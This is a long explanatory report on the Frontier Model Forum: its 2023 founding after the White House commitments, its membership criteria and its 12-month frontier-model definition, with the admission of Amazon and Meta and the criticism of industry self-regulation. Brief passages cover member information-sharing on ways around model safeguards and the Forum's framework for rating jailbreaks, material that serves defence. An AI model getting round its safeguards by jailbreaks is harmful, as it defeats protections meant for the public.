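# The Frontier Model Forum: Founding, Membership and Governance

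## What is the Frontier Model Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit trade body for companies that build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Member firms fund the Forum through fees and supply its directors, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it. The Forum describes its main concern on its about page as "significant risks to public safety and security". It means chiefly the risk that a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mount an advanced cyberattack. The Forum lists five workstreams in its site menu: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI-Nuclear, AI Security and Frontier Frameworks. None of them is about copyright, bias or employment.

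The Forum publishes shared practices, supports research and passes information between firms. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Some of these grew out of working groups. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports that biosafety experts from inside and outside the firms met every two months, and that their meetings contributed to three of the briefs. Most of the Forum's support for research goes through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million grant fund that the four founding firms and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone troubleshoot experiments with viruses. Member firms exchange information under an agreement they signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the agreement covers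 weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

### Frontier models, open weights and safety frameworks

In ordinary language, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "General-purpose" means that it can write, program and answer questions in many fields, unlike a system that only plays chess or reads X-rays. The models that qualify change over time, because today's leading model will be ordinary in a year or two. Legislators need a more stable definition, and Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that they have tied the term to the amount of computation used in training. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. California and New York set theirs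 at 10^26, ten times higher.

The Forum measures performance instead. For membership purposes, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, based on a range of standard benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A model presented in December 2026 would qualify if it beat every model in wide use since December 2025 or earlier, even if several models from the past year were better. The Forum says it deliberately chose a definition broader than "state of the art" so that more developers could contribute.

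A relative test like this gets stricter as models improve, while a number in a statute has to be amended. But the Forum's definition is vague. It does not specify which benchmarks count, how many a model must win, or how many users make a deployment "wide", so reasonable people could disagree about a borderline model.

The term "open-weight" describes who holds a model, regardless of how capable it is. A model's weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. A developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet. A developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Strictly, "open source" also requires releasing more, such as the code and information about the training data, but people in the industry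 often use the two terms interchangeably. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026) uses both in one paragraph, where the Canadian developer Cohere released its Command A+ model "as open source" and its co-founder explains why the company releases "open-weight models". The difference matters for safety because the operator of a closed model can still watch for misuse, block a customer or repair a faulty safeguard after release, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

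A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy for handling the gravest risks from its own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual parts, and an invented case shows how they fit together:

1. The developer identifies a risk, for instance that a model could help an unskilled person attack a power grid.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of hacking skill at which that risk would become serious.
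3. It tests its models to find out whether they have reached the threshold.
4. If one has, and could enable serious harm as it stands, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer.

Frameworks also contain risk governance rules, which set out who in the company makes these decisions. Each developer writes its own thresholds and normally runs its own tests, so it decides how strict its framework is.

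Every member of the Forum has published a framework, and the Forum counts its role in developing the idea among its main achievements. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than double the number at the start of that year. The Forum has six members, so at least half of these companies do not belong to it.

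### Trade association, charity or regulator?

A non-profit organisation has no owners who take its profits. The term doesn't specify whom the organisation serves, and US tax law distinguishes between several kinds of non-profit. Charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. *Belmont Citizens Forum Inc*, an entry for an unrelated local charity in ProPublica's database of non-profits, lists the purposes that qualify, which include religious, educational, charitable and scientific ones and "testing for public safety". Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

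The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), which covers business leagues and trade associations. These organizations promote their members' common interests and are funded by their dues. Fortune (2023) called the Forum a "trade organization" on the day it launched. The Forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" and says it provides public benefits and does not lobby. The two descriptions are compatible, because an industry can have a common interest in preventing a disaster, which would also benefit the public. But a trade association answers to its members when their interests conflict with the public's.

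The Forum still engages with government, which the statement about lobbying does not rule out. Its *Publications* page lists one appearance before Congress and five written comments to US government bodies on topics such as the misuse of models and the security of AI agents.

The Forum is also not a regulator, which is a public authority with legal powers. The United States has no regulator dedicated to frontier AI, but members of Congress have drafted plans for one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under discussion in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

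A self-regulatory organisation falls between a trade association and a regulator. An industry runs it, but it can make rules for its members and punish those who break them. The standard American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for brokerage firms and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency. The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science, and to facilitate information-sharing, but not to enforce rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that these three companies were planning an organisation on the FINRA model. If the report is right, some of the Forum's own members wanted a body with enforcement powers, which the Forum currently lacks.

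### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Forum |
| 25 October 2023 | The four founders name Chris Meserole as executive director |
| 20 May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join |
| March 2025 | The member firms sign an information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announces on 28 March |
| 22 December 2025 | The Forum presents its first annual report, covering July 2023 to June 2025 |
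| 4 June 2026 | Meserole testifies before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives |
| By 10 November 2026 | The Forum releases version 1.0 of a scheme for rating jailbreaks |

The Forum began slowly. It hired its executive director in October 2023 and its first employee in March 2024, according to its tax return, as reproduced by the data site Siviq. It published more once it had staff, going from one brief in 2023 to seven in 2024. It then published eight briefs and technical reports in 2025 and seven more in the first seven months of 2026.

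Members of the Frontier Model Forum were sharing information before the agreement that now governs the practice. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum already described information-sharing as central to its work and said that member firms "share lessons learned". The agreement came ten months later and defined the categories of information to be exchanged.

The annual report is the first the Forum lists, though it had published a "Year in Review" in December 2023 and a progress update in August 2024. The table uses the date of Meserole's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, which opens the report and which the Forum posted along with it.

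The June 2026 hearing, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape*, dealt with the effect of AI on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The notice named four witnesses. Meserole spoke for the Forum, and Google, a member firm, was represented separately by Sandra Joyce, its head of threat intelligence. The other two came from a security start-up and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

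The last entry is a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks yield nothing of practical use, while others could give an attacker a working weapon, and without a common scale two companies may rate the same one differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes combining scores in four categories: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it opens, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens this to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. The Forum's announcement is undated, but Ferreira's article appeared on 10 November 2026,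 so the framework was released on or before that day. The Forum is taking public comments on it until 21 December 2026.

### Which documents are public?

A fair amount of information about the Forum is public. Its website has pages on its mission, scope, governance, funding, membership conditions, grant fund and information-sharing, as well as its briefs, reports and comments to government. The annual report names the directors and gives one page of headline finances. The most detailed public record is the Form 990, the yearly return that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file. In its return for July 2023 to June 2024, the Forum itemises its income and spending, lists its directors, and answers standard questions about its policies. Meserole's written evidence to Congress, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), is also public.

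Documents that would show how the Forum makes decisions are harder to find. Its list of publications, which runs to July 2026, includes no charter, bylaws, board minutes or fee schedule. It includes the announcement of the information-sharing agreement but not the agreement itself. Some of these documents certainly exist, and copies may be available elsewhere. The tax return shows that the Forum is a Delaware corporation, which is formed by filing a certificate of incorporation, its charter, with the state. In the same return, the Forum reports that it keeps minutes of board and committee meetings and has a conflict-of-interest policy. Its *Membership* page asks firms to commit to at least three years of financial support but doesn't give an amount.

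Federal tax law allows this. It requires the Forum to show its return to anyone who asks, but not to post its bylaws or minutes. Organisations are also asked on the return how they make their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. The Forum replied that it had spent its first year developing these documents, that its website now had more information on membership, governance and mandate, and that it planned "to do more" the following year. It has since added the annual report, which includes a page of finances, but its list still does not include the governing documents.

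## Why did four competitors found it in 2023?

Five days before they launched the Forum, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would establish or join a body much like it. This promise is the best-documented reason for the Forum's existence, but it doesn't explain the companies' motives, since no law compelled them to make it. The founders cited safety problems too large for one firm. Their critics thought the companies wanted to hold off regulation or write it themselves.

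### The White House commitments

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, politicians in Washington pressed AI companies to take voluntary steps while Congress considered what to do. On 4 May 2023, the White House met with four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google (White House, 2023). Their companies founded the Forum twelve weeks later.

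On 21 July the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, these four plus Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight promises. Among other things, the companies agreed to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses ("red-teaming"), guard unreleased model weights against theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.

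The second commitment led to the Forum. The companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Such a body could also share information about new capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and set up technical working groups. The companies would involve governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate".

The commitments had two limits. The companies intended to keep them only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. And where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The promise of red-teaming therefore did not extend to the chatbots that people were already using.

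The four future founders had also made a narrower pledge of their own. Microsoft (2023) set it out in a document dated 19 July, two days before the White House announcement. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI would work with the White House and other federal agencies to "identify or establish a focused forum". This forum would recommend standards for evaluating new safety and security problems and for reducing large-scale risks. The standards had to be definite enough for third parties to check independently. The companies would update the White House on their progress at the end of 2023.

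So the group of four and the idea of a forum both existed before the ceremony, which took place five days before the companies announced the Forum. Microsoft did not explain why the pledge covered four companies when seven were about to sign the general commitments.

### The joint announcement

The four companies announced the Forum on 26 July in a joint text, which Anthropic (2023) and the others each published. They gave it four objectives:

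1. To advance safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations of models.
2. To identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and help the public understand the technology.
3. To share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies.
4. To support applications of AI to large social problems, such as climate change and cancer.

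The fourth objective looks out of place in a safety organisation, and it no longer appears among the Forum's mandates. Its origin is easy to trace, because the founders took it almost word for word from the White House commitments. They borrowed other phrases too:

| Subject | White House commitments, 21 July | Joint announcement, 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those "more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Those that exceed "the most advanced existing models" |
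| Information-sharing | On "trust and safety risks", among companies and governments | On "trust and safety risks", with policymakers, academics, civil society and companies |
| Public understanding | Helping citizens understand the technology's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" | Helping the public understand the same four things |
| Useful applications | Climate change, early cancer detection, cyber threats | The same three examples in the same order |

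The founders did not mention the commitments in their announcement, but the overlap is too close to be a coincidence.

The founders defined frontier models as large models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Members had to develop and deploy such models. Taken literally, the definition excluded every model on the market on launch day, including the founders' own, because a deployed model is an existing model and can't exceed itself. The founders presumably meant that each new generation should outperform the last. Similar wording in the White House text caused less trouble because it compared future models with those available in July 2023. The Forum's current definition avoids the problem by comparing a model only with those in wide use for at least 12 months.

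The definition also gave an early clue to what the Forum would work on. In *Major AI companies form group to research, keep control of AI* (2023), the Financial Times inferred that the Forum would concentrate on risks from considerably more powerful systems, rather than the questions about copyright, data protection and privacy that regulators were then asking. The Forum's present workstreams on biology, cyberattacks and nuclear risks suggest that this was right.

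For the first year, the founders planned to work on best practices, safety research and information-sharing. Their research list included adversarial robustness (making models resist deliberate attempts to mislead them), mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). It also included access for independent researchers. They planned to first produce a public library of tests and benchmarks for frontier models.

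Much of the organisation did not exist yet. The companies promised to establish an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" over the coming months. They also promised a charter, governance arrangements and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead the work. Of these bodies, only the advisory board could give outsiders a standing role.

The founders also said they would consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks" on the design of the Forum. An early page on the Forum's website repeats the passage almost unchanged, but says the consultation will be about the Forum's "work". This small change could matter because people consulted about an organisation's design can ask who should sit on its board, whereas the companies may treat the board as settled if they are consulting about its work.

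### What did the founders hope to gain?

The founders said they formed the Forum because they faced the same unsolved problems. Google had already written on 21 July, in *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, that "None of us can get AI right on our own". Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, made the same point in the joint announcement.

In the White House text, the companies accepted that testing models for safety and dangerous capabilities was still an open area of research. CNN (2023) reported that, the day before the launch, Amodei had warned senators that within two to three years AI could help malicious people without specialised knowledge build biological weapons. A good test for this danger is expensive to develop, and a company loses little if its rivals use it too. Each company also benefits from the others' safety, since a disaster involving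 one firm's model would probably bring new restrictions on all of them.

However, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so rivals have to be careful when they cooperate. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that other researchers had worried about this law limiting cooperation on AI safety, but thought the White House's support for information-sharing might ease that worry. If so, the commitments gave the companies both a task and some political cover for working on it together, which may partly explain why they acted that July.

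Common technical problems do not explain why the companies needed a new organisation, because Google and Microsoft had already helped to found the Partnership on AI in 2016. The Partnership is a non-profit that promotes responsible uses of AI and has members from industry, academia and civil society. One advantage of a body made up only of frontier developers is that its members can discuss weaknesses in their safeguards among themselves, but the founders did not give this reason in their announcement. They said that the Forum would build on the Partnership's work and look for ways to support it.

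The evidence that the companies were keeping a promise to the White House is stronger, because it is in writing. It includes Microsoft's pledge of 19 July, the borrowed phrases, and Google's progress report from later in 2023, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*. Under the second commitment, Google first lists establishing the Forum with other leading companies. Walker, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined President Biden for the event on 21 July, according to IoT World Today's *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*. The same three then supplied statements for the Forum's launch.

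But the Forum was looser than the arrangement Microsoft had described a week earlier. The founders no longer promised standards that third parties could check, and they left out the year-end update to the White House. They still aimed to enable independent evaluations.

The founders were also fairly open about wanting to influence future rules. When OpenAI signed the White House commitments, its vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said in *Moving AI governance forward* that policymakers around the world were considering new laws. She said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices to that ongoing discussion". In the Forum's announcement, the companies offered to "feed into" the work of the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and into trade and technology talks between the United States and the European Union.

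The timing fits this motive. CNN described the launch as part of a move towards voluntary guardrails before an expected push for binding legislation that autumn. The European Union was negotiating a law that it might finish within the year, and the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had planned nine further panels on AI from September. A company with a worked-out safety practice had a good chance of seeing lawmakers adopt it. This shows that the founders expected rules and wanted a part in drafting them, but it doesn't show that they wanted weak ones.

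Reassuring the public is the motive with the weakest evidence. The Financial Times reported the launch in the context of growing public anxiety and said that AI bosses had "struck a reassuring tone". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had recently opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of data and its chatbot's false statements about people. In the White House commitments, the companies described red-teaming as essential for public confidence. They probably gave some thought to appearances, but the evidence is circumstantial, and reassuring the public would have been a welcome side effect whatever their reasons for founding the Forum.

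### Were the companies trying to avoid regulation?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that the companies' reassurances were "an attempt to avoid regulation" and that she was very sceptical of their ability to regulate themselves. She thought fears that machines would "come alive and take over" distracted people from existing harms such as data theft, surveillance and insecure work. In her view, rules had to come from a government that represents the people.

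Others pointed to the industry's record. At a hearing on 25 July, the Republican senator Josh Hawley named Google, Meta and Microsoft and said the firms now developing AI had escaped oversight during the fights over social media. "We're talking about the same people," he said. He spoke a day before the launch, so his remark was about the companies and not the Forum. Zakrzewski and Tiku (2023) quoted it in *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, a Washington Post report, alongside a more general complaint from consumer advocates that self-regulatory bodies divert policymakers from passing laws.

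Some critics doubted that the Forum would have much effect. In Futurism's *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, Harrison Dupré called it "mostly symbolic" because the government could not enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. She welcomed the cooperation but noted that all the members had a financial incentive to keep releasing products. The White House commitments met similar objections. IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership* reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, found a few sound practices in them but called them "vague and voluntary". He asked for an executive order to back them up.

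Anyone who argues that the companies wanted to avoid regulation has to account for Microsoft's proposals. In its document of 19 July, Microsoft supported a licensing system for highly capable models and a new regulator to run it. Developers above a threshold would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and have outside experts test their models before release. Operators of AI data centres would also need licences. Microsoft may have expected little of this to become law, but a company that simply wanted to be left alone would not have asked for it. However, the document shows only Microsoft's position, and the other three founders did not sign up to its licensing plan.

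A licensing plan fits better with the other charge, that the largest companies wanted to write the rules, because they can absorb licence costs that a new competitor may not be able to afford. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, a smaller company that makes AI writing software, raised a similar concern in AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI*. He supported a government role but warned that regulation must not create "a new generation of tech monopolies". Microsoft answered that licensing should apply only to a small number of very advanced models.

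Altman had faced the same suspicion on a world tour in May and June, when audiences asked whether his calls for regulation would help OpenAI and hurt its competitors. In Jordan he replied that OpenAI was not asking governments to regulate current models, open-source models or small companies. He wanted rules for a future system as smart as "all of human civilization". This reassured small competitors somewhat, but it also meant that OpenAI's existing products needed no new rules. Zakrzewski and Tiku saw the same focus on future models in the Forum's definition.

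The founders said little in response to their critics on the day of the launch. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft referred Fortune to the press release, and Anthropic did not respond. In the release, Makanju had written that AI "requires oversight and governance", but did not say who should provide them. Asked about Meta's absence, an OpenAI spokeswoman, Kayla Wood, told the Washington Post that this was only "an initial launch" and that more companies were welcome.

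Outside observers made a better case for the companies. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the White House commitments a "valuable first step", provided that binding regulation followed (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House had described them in much the same way. Ee and O'Brien thought that the Forum lent weight to the commitments but left open whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

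Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, assumed the companies were acting in their own interest. Confino (2023) quoted him in Fortune as saying that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist. Fagan expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but still use it, because the companies knew how their systems worked and regulators would "always be behind". The companies had knowledge and money for research, but the government had the power to make the rules, so he thought the policymaker was responsible for preventing undue influence, not the organisation trying to exert it.

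Fagan is realistic about trade associations, but he expects a lot of lawmakers. They have to recognise bad advice to resist it, and by his own account the companies will always know more than lawmakers do. Lawmakers would need their own experts, or advice from researchers the companies do not pay. They also have to pass a law before they can use the power Fagan credits them with. More than three years after the launch, Congress was still discussing bills to create a regulator for frontier AI. Bender and the consumer advocates had feared such a delay, but the delay itself does not show that the Forum caused it.

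## What must a company show to join, and how did Amazon and Meta get in?

A company must show the Forum that it can build or run frontier models, takes their dangers seriously, and will contribute work and money. The founders set these conditions at the launch, and the Forum has since loosened the capability requirement and tightened the safety one. Only Amazon and Meta have joined since the launch, and the Forum still counted both as members when its director testified to Congress in June 2026.

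### How the conditions have changed

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, they gave each condition a line or two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, is a good deal more specific:

| Condition | July 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Develops and deploys frontier models | Gives evidence of the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" such models |
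| Safety | Demonstrates "strong commitment", including through technical and institutional approaches | Publicly acknowledges public safety and societal risks; publishes guidelines for evaluating and reducing them; has review processes that may delay or suspend deployment; supports third-party evaluations and independent studies |
| Contribution | Is willing to join in shared projects and support the Forum's development | Commits to taking part in workshops and activities, and to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years |

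In 2023 a company had to both develop and deploy frontier models. Under the later wording, either is enough. A cloud provider could qualify by running another developer's model for its customers, and a laboratory could qualify with a model it had built but not released. The Forum still writes "develop and deploy" in the introduction to the page containing the criterion, but it uses "or" in the criterion itself and in the summary in its December 2025 annual report.

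A reader who commented on the launch announcement was surprised to see Microsoft among the founders, and suspected that its abilities were not near the frontier "except for their access to OpenAI's stuff". If so, Microsoft deployed frontier models but did not develop them, and would meet the later criterion but not the original one.

The later criterion also focuses more on the company than on its products. A well-funded newcomer might have the necessary expertise and resources before releasing anything. The words "at scale" shift the focus slightly back toward products, since they seem to rule out a company that offers a powerful model to only a handful of customers.

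The Forum's safety requirements became more demanding. A company could have met the 2023 condition largely with good intentions, whereas the newer list, headed "Track record of safety", consists mostly of things an applicant must already have done or set up. For example, the applicant must assess the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, not only just before release.

Applicants must accept that frontier models pose both public safety risks and "societal risks", a term that usually covers harms such as discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. They must also support independent studies of the models' impact on society, although the Forum itself mostly leaves societal questions to others.

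The founders' conditions did not mention money, though "supporting the development and functioning of the initiative" probably implied it. The later version makes the payment explicit.

### The 12-month definition, step by step

To apply any of these versions, the Forum needs to know which models are frontier models. Its current definition compares a model with every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director gave Congress figures that show how this works, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering problems.

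Suppose that a company had asked on 1 March 2026 whether its model qualified:

1. The starting point is 12 months earlier, 1 March 2025. Only models in wide use by then count as competitors.
2. The best of these scored roughly 60%, going by Meserole's figure for the beginning of 2025.
3. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the leading models at the beginning of 2026, scored around 80%. It passes.
4. An imaginary new model that scored 55% fails, even if its developer had released it that morning.

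A real assessment would be less clear-cut, because the Forum has not named its benchmarks and a model could outperform its older competitors at programming but do worse at mathematics.

The same figures show how much wider this definition is than the alternatives. Google's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 also scored around 80%, so that was roughly the state of the art. Now take a model that scored 70%:

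| Definition of a frontier model | Score needed on 1 March 2026 | Does a model with 70% qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' definition of 2023 | More than about 80% | No |
| "State of the art" | About 80% | No |
| The 12-month definition | More than about 60% | Yes |

The founders' definition was the narrowest, because a developer's model had to surpass the best existing models. Under the 12-month definition, a developer can be well behind the leaders and still qualify if its new model beats the best model customers were already using a year ago. In effect, the Forum tolerates a lag of up to a year, which is generous given that the leading score on this benchmark rose by about 20 percentage points in that time.

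But by 1 March 2027, Opus 4.6 will have been on the market for more than a year, so a new model with 70% will no longer be good enough. An older model keeps its status for some time after a rival overtakes it, because the rival enters the comparison only after 12 months of wide use. A company that led the field and then stopped releasing models would therefore not lose its place on the frontier immediately.

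Anthropic reported a score of 93% for a newer model, Mythos, but because of the phrase "widely deployed", Mythos probably does not yet make the test harder for other companies. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing where Meserole testified, said the most advanced of the new models had gone to only about 50 large companies because it was too dangerous for public release. He did not name it in the transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), but almost certainly meant Mythos. A model with such a restricted release can itself be a frontier model, since the definition does not require the candidate to be in wide use, but it does not count against other companies' models until it has been widely available for a year. This seems sensible, because otherwise one company could push its competitors below the line with a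 model that few people could try.

A company can also rely on tests of high-risk capabilities instead of ordinary benchmarks. These measure how much a model could help with dangerous tasks, such as work on viruses or a cyberattack. A general-purpose model with middling scores elsewhere could qualify because it was unusually good at hacking. This means a worrying result can help a company join, but the tests are reasonable to include because the Forum is concerned with weapons and cyberattacks.

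### Which conditions are tests, and which are judgements?

Anyone can check online whether a company has publicly acknowledged the risks of frontier models and published guidelines for dealing with them. The Forum can check from its own accounts whether a member is paying. Most of the other conditions depend on judgement.

This is true even of capability, despite the apparent precision of the 12-month definition. The choice of benchmarks is open, and the definition covers models, while the membership criterion concerns a company's expertise and resources. The Forum does not say that an applicant must already have a model that meets the definition. Someone therefore has to decide whether a company meets the criterion if it has the researchers and computing power to build such a model but has not yet done so.

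The condition on safety reviews is even more open to interpretation. It asks for processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company whose review committee had twice postponed a release because of test results could meet it, but so could a company with a written policy, never used, that allows its chief executive to postpone a release. Most people would think the first company had the better record.

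"Support" for safety research is an equally broad term. It could mean giving outside testers several weeks with a model before release or paying for a single academic study. The Forum sets no minimum, but it specifies that the research must include third-party evaluations and independent work on societal impact, so a company can't satisfy the condition only with research by its own staff.

The "track record" list contains little about results. The Forum asks for statements, procedures and research, but not for an account of what has gone wrong with a company's models or how it responded. An applicant with excellent documents and a poor history could therefore make a respectable case, though the assessors might well ask about that history, and the criteria allow them to reject the applicant.

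Some vagueness is hard to avoid when the technology changes this quickly. A fixed list of benchmarks would soon be out of date, and companies could prepare specifically for it. But the vagueness also means that outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Forum applies its criteria. It would help if the Forum explained its reasons for admitting each company, which it has done only once, briefly, for Amazon and Meta.

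### How Amazon and Meta joined

The Frontier Model Forum announced Amazon and Meta as new members on 20 May 2024, nearly ten months after its launch. It said that, like all members, they had to show they were "actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models" and had a record of building safety measures into their development process.

Both parts of this requirement are closer to the later criteria than to those of 2023. The Forum already asked for a track record and already accepted companies that only built or only deployed frontier models. "Building toward" is the loosest wording in any version, because a company can build toward a frontier model for years without producing one. The definition of a frontier model may not yet have been updated, since MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety* still explained the term with the founders' 2023 wording.

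Neither the Forum nor the companies said what evidence Amazon and Meta had supplied. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that the company had long been committed to "a safer and open AI ecosystem" and that the Forum would let it continue this work, with a focus on identifying and sharing best practices. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of public policy, said that Amazon's AI was already "reliable, secure, safe" and promised to help advance the science and standards of AI safety. Neither mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other particular danger. Both men presented membership as a continuation of their companies' existing work and did not announce any changes made in order to join.

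Amazon and Meta had already agreed to establish or join a body of this kind when they signed the White House commitments, although neither mentioned this in its statement.

Before Meta joined, some people had been pleased by its absence. Shortly after the launch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI, wrote that the new body seemed "much better once I realized that Meta is not on the list". The commenter reasoned that Meta would presumably not want to give up its riskiest practices, so a group without Meta might demand something of its members. If Meta had joined without changing its approach, the commenter would have suspected that "the whole thing was for show".

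Another reader agreed that Meta was bad at safety but doubted that anyone had frozen it out, and hoped it would improve and join. When a newcomer asked what was wrong with Meta, someone answered that it tended to share its model weights and did not seem concerned about catastrophic risks. By contrast, this person said, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did research on keeping AI under human control and had leaders who talked about such risks. The commenter apologised for having no time to find sources.

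Meta's absence was weak evidence that the Forum had standards. Amazon and the start-up Inflection had signed the same White House commitments and were missing too, and the four founders had agreed to work together on a forum before the launch. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that Meta had applied. OpenAI's spokeswoman had said on the day of the launch that more companies were welcome. If the founders were keeping out companies with poor safety practices, Microsoft's inclusion was odd, since the reader who was surprised by it also thought Microsoft was bad on safety.

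By the first commenter's test, Meta's entry in 2024 should have been a disappointment unless Meta had changed. Nothing in Clegg's statement suggests that it had, and he still described openness as a virtue. But that test makes sense only if membership is supposed to be a mark of good conduct. Another commenter thought the Forum's main value was in showing which evaluations and standards were workable for "a sizable number" of developers, so that regulators could then require them of everyone. On that view, Meta's membership made the Forum more useful, because a practice that works for both Meta and Anthropic is more convincing than one that only the most cautious companies have tried.

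The Forum leans towards this second view on capability, since it deliberately widened the definition, and towards the first on safety, since it asks for a record. The two aims conflict when a company is important but careless. Admitting it would make membership a weaker sign of good practice, but excluding it would give the company that most needs to learn from the others less chance to do so.

### Who are the members in December 2026?

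The Forum appears to have the same six members as in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The best evidence is Meserole's testimony to Congress on 4 June 2026. Meserole named all six in writing and again aloud, under oath, and wrote that every member was party to the Forum's information-sharing agreement. The Forum's December 2025 annual report also listed one director from each of the six, including Polina Zvyagina, Meta's director of AI policy and governance.

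There is no sign that any company has joined since Amazon and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum's own news list, as of September 2026, records their arrival but no later change in membership. The Forum would probably have announced a new member, as it did in 2024. It might be less eager to announce a departure, so the list is weaker evidence that no one has left.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced its scheme for rating jailbreaks, with statements of support from people at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody from Meta. The Forum has only six members, so the absence is noticeable. Sarah Heck of Anthropic thanked security experts "across member companies" but didn't name the companies. Meta may have left the Forum, but it may also have played little part in this project, had reservations about it or simply not supplied a quotation.

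The list of companies on the Frontier Model Forum's home page is a poor guide to current membership. In November 2026, it named only the four founders. It left out Amazon as well as Meta, although a vice-president of Amazon Web Services had just endorsed the jailbreak scheme and said that the company was glad to have contributed to it.

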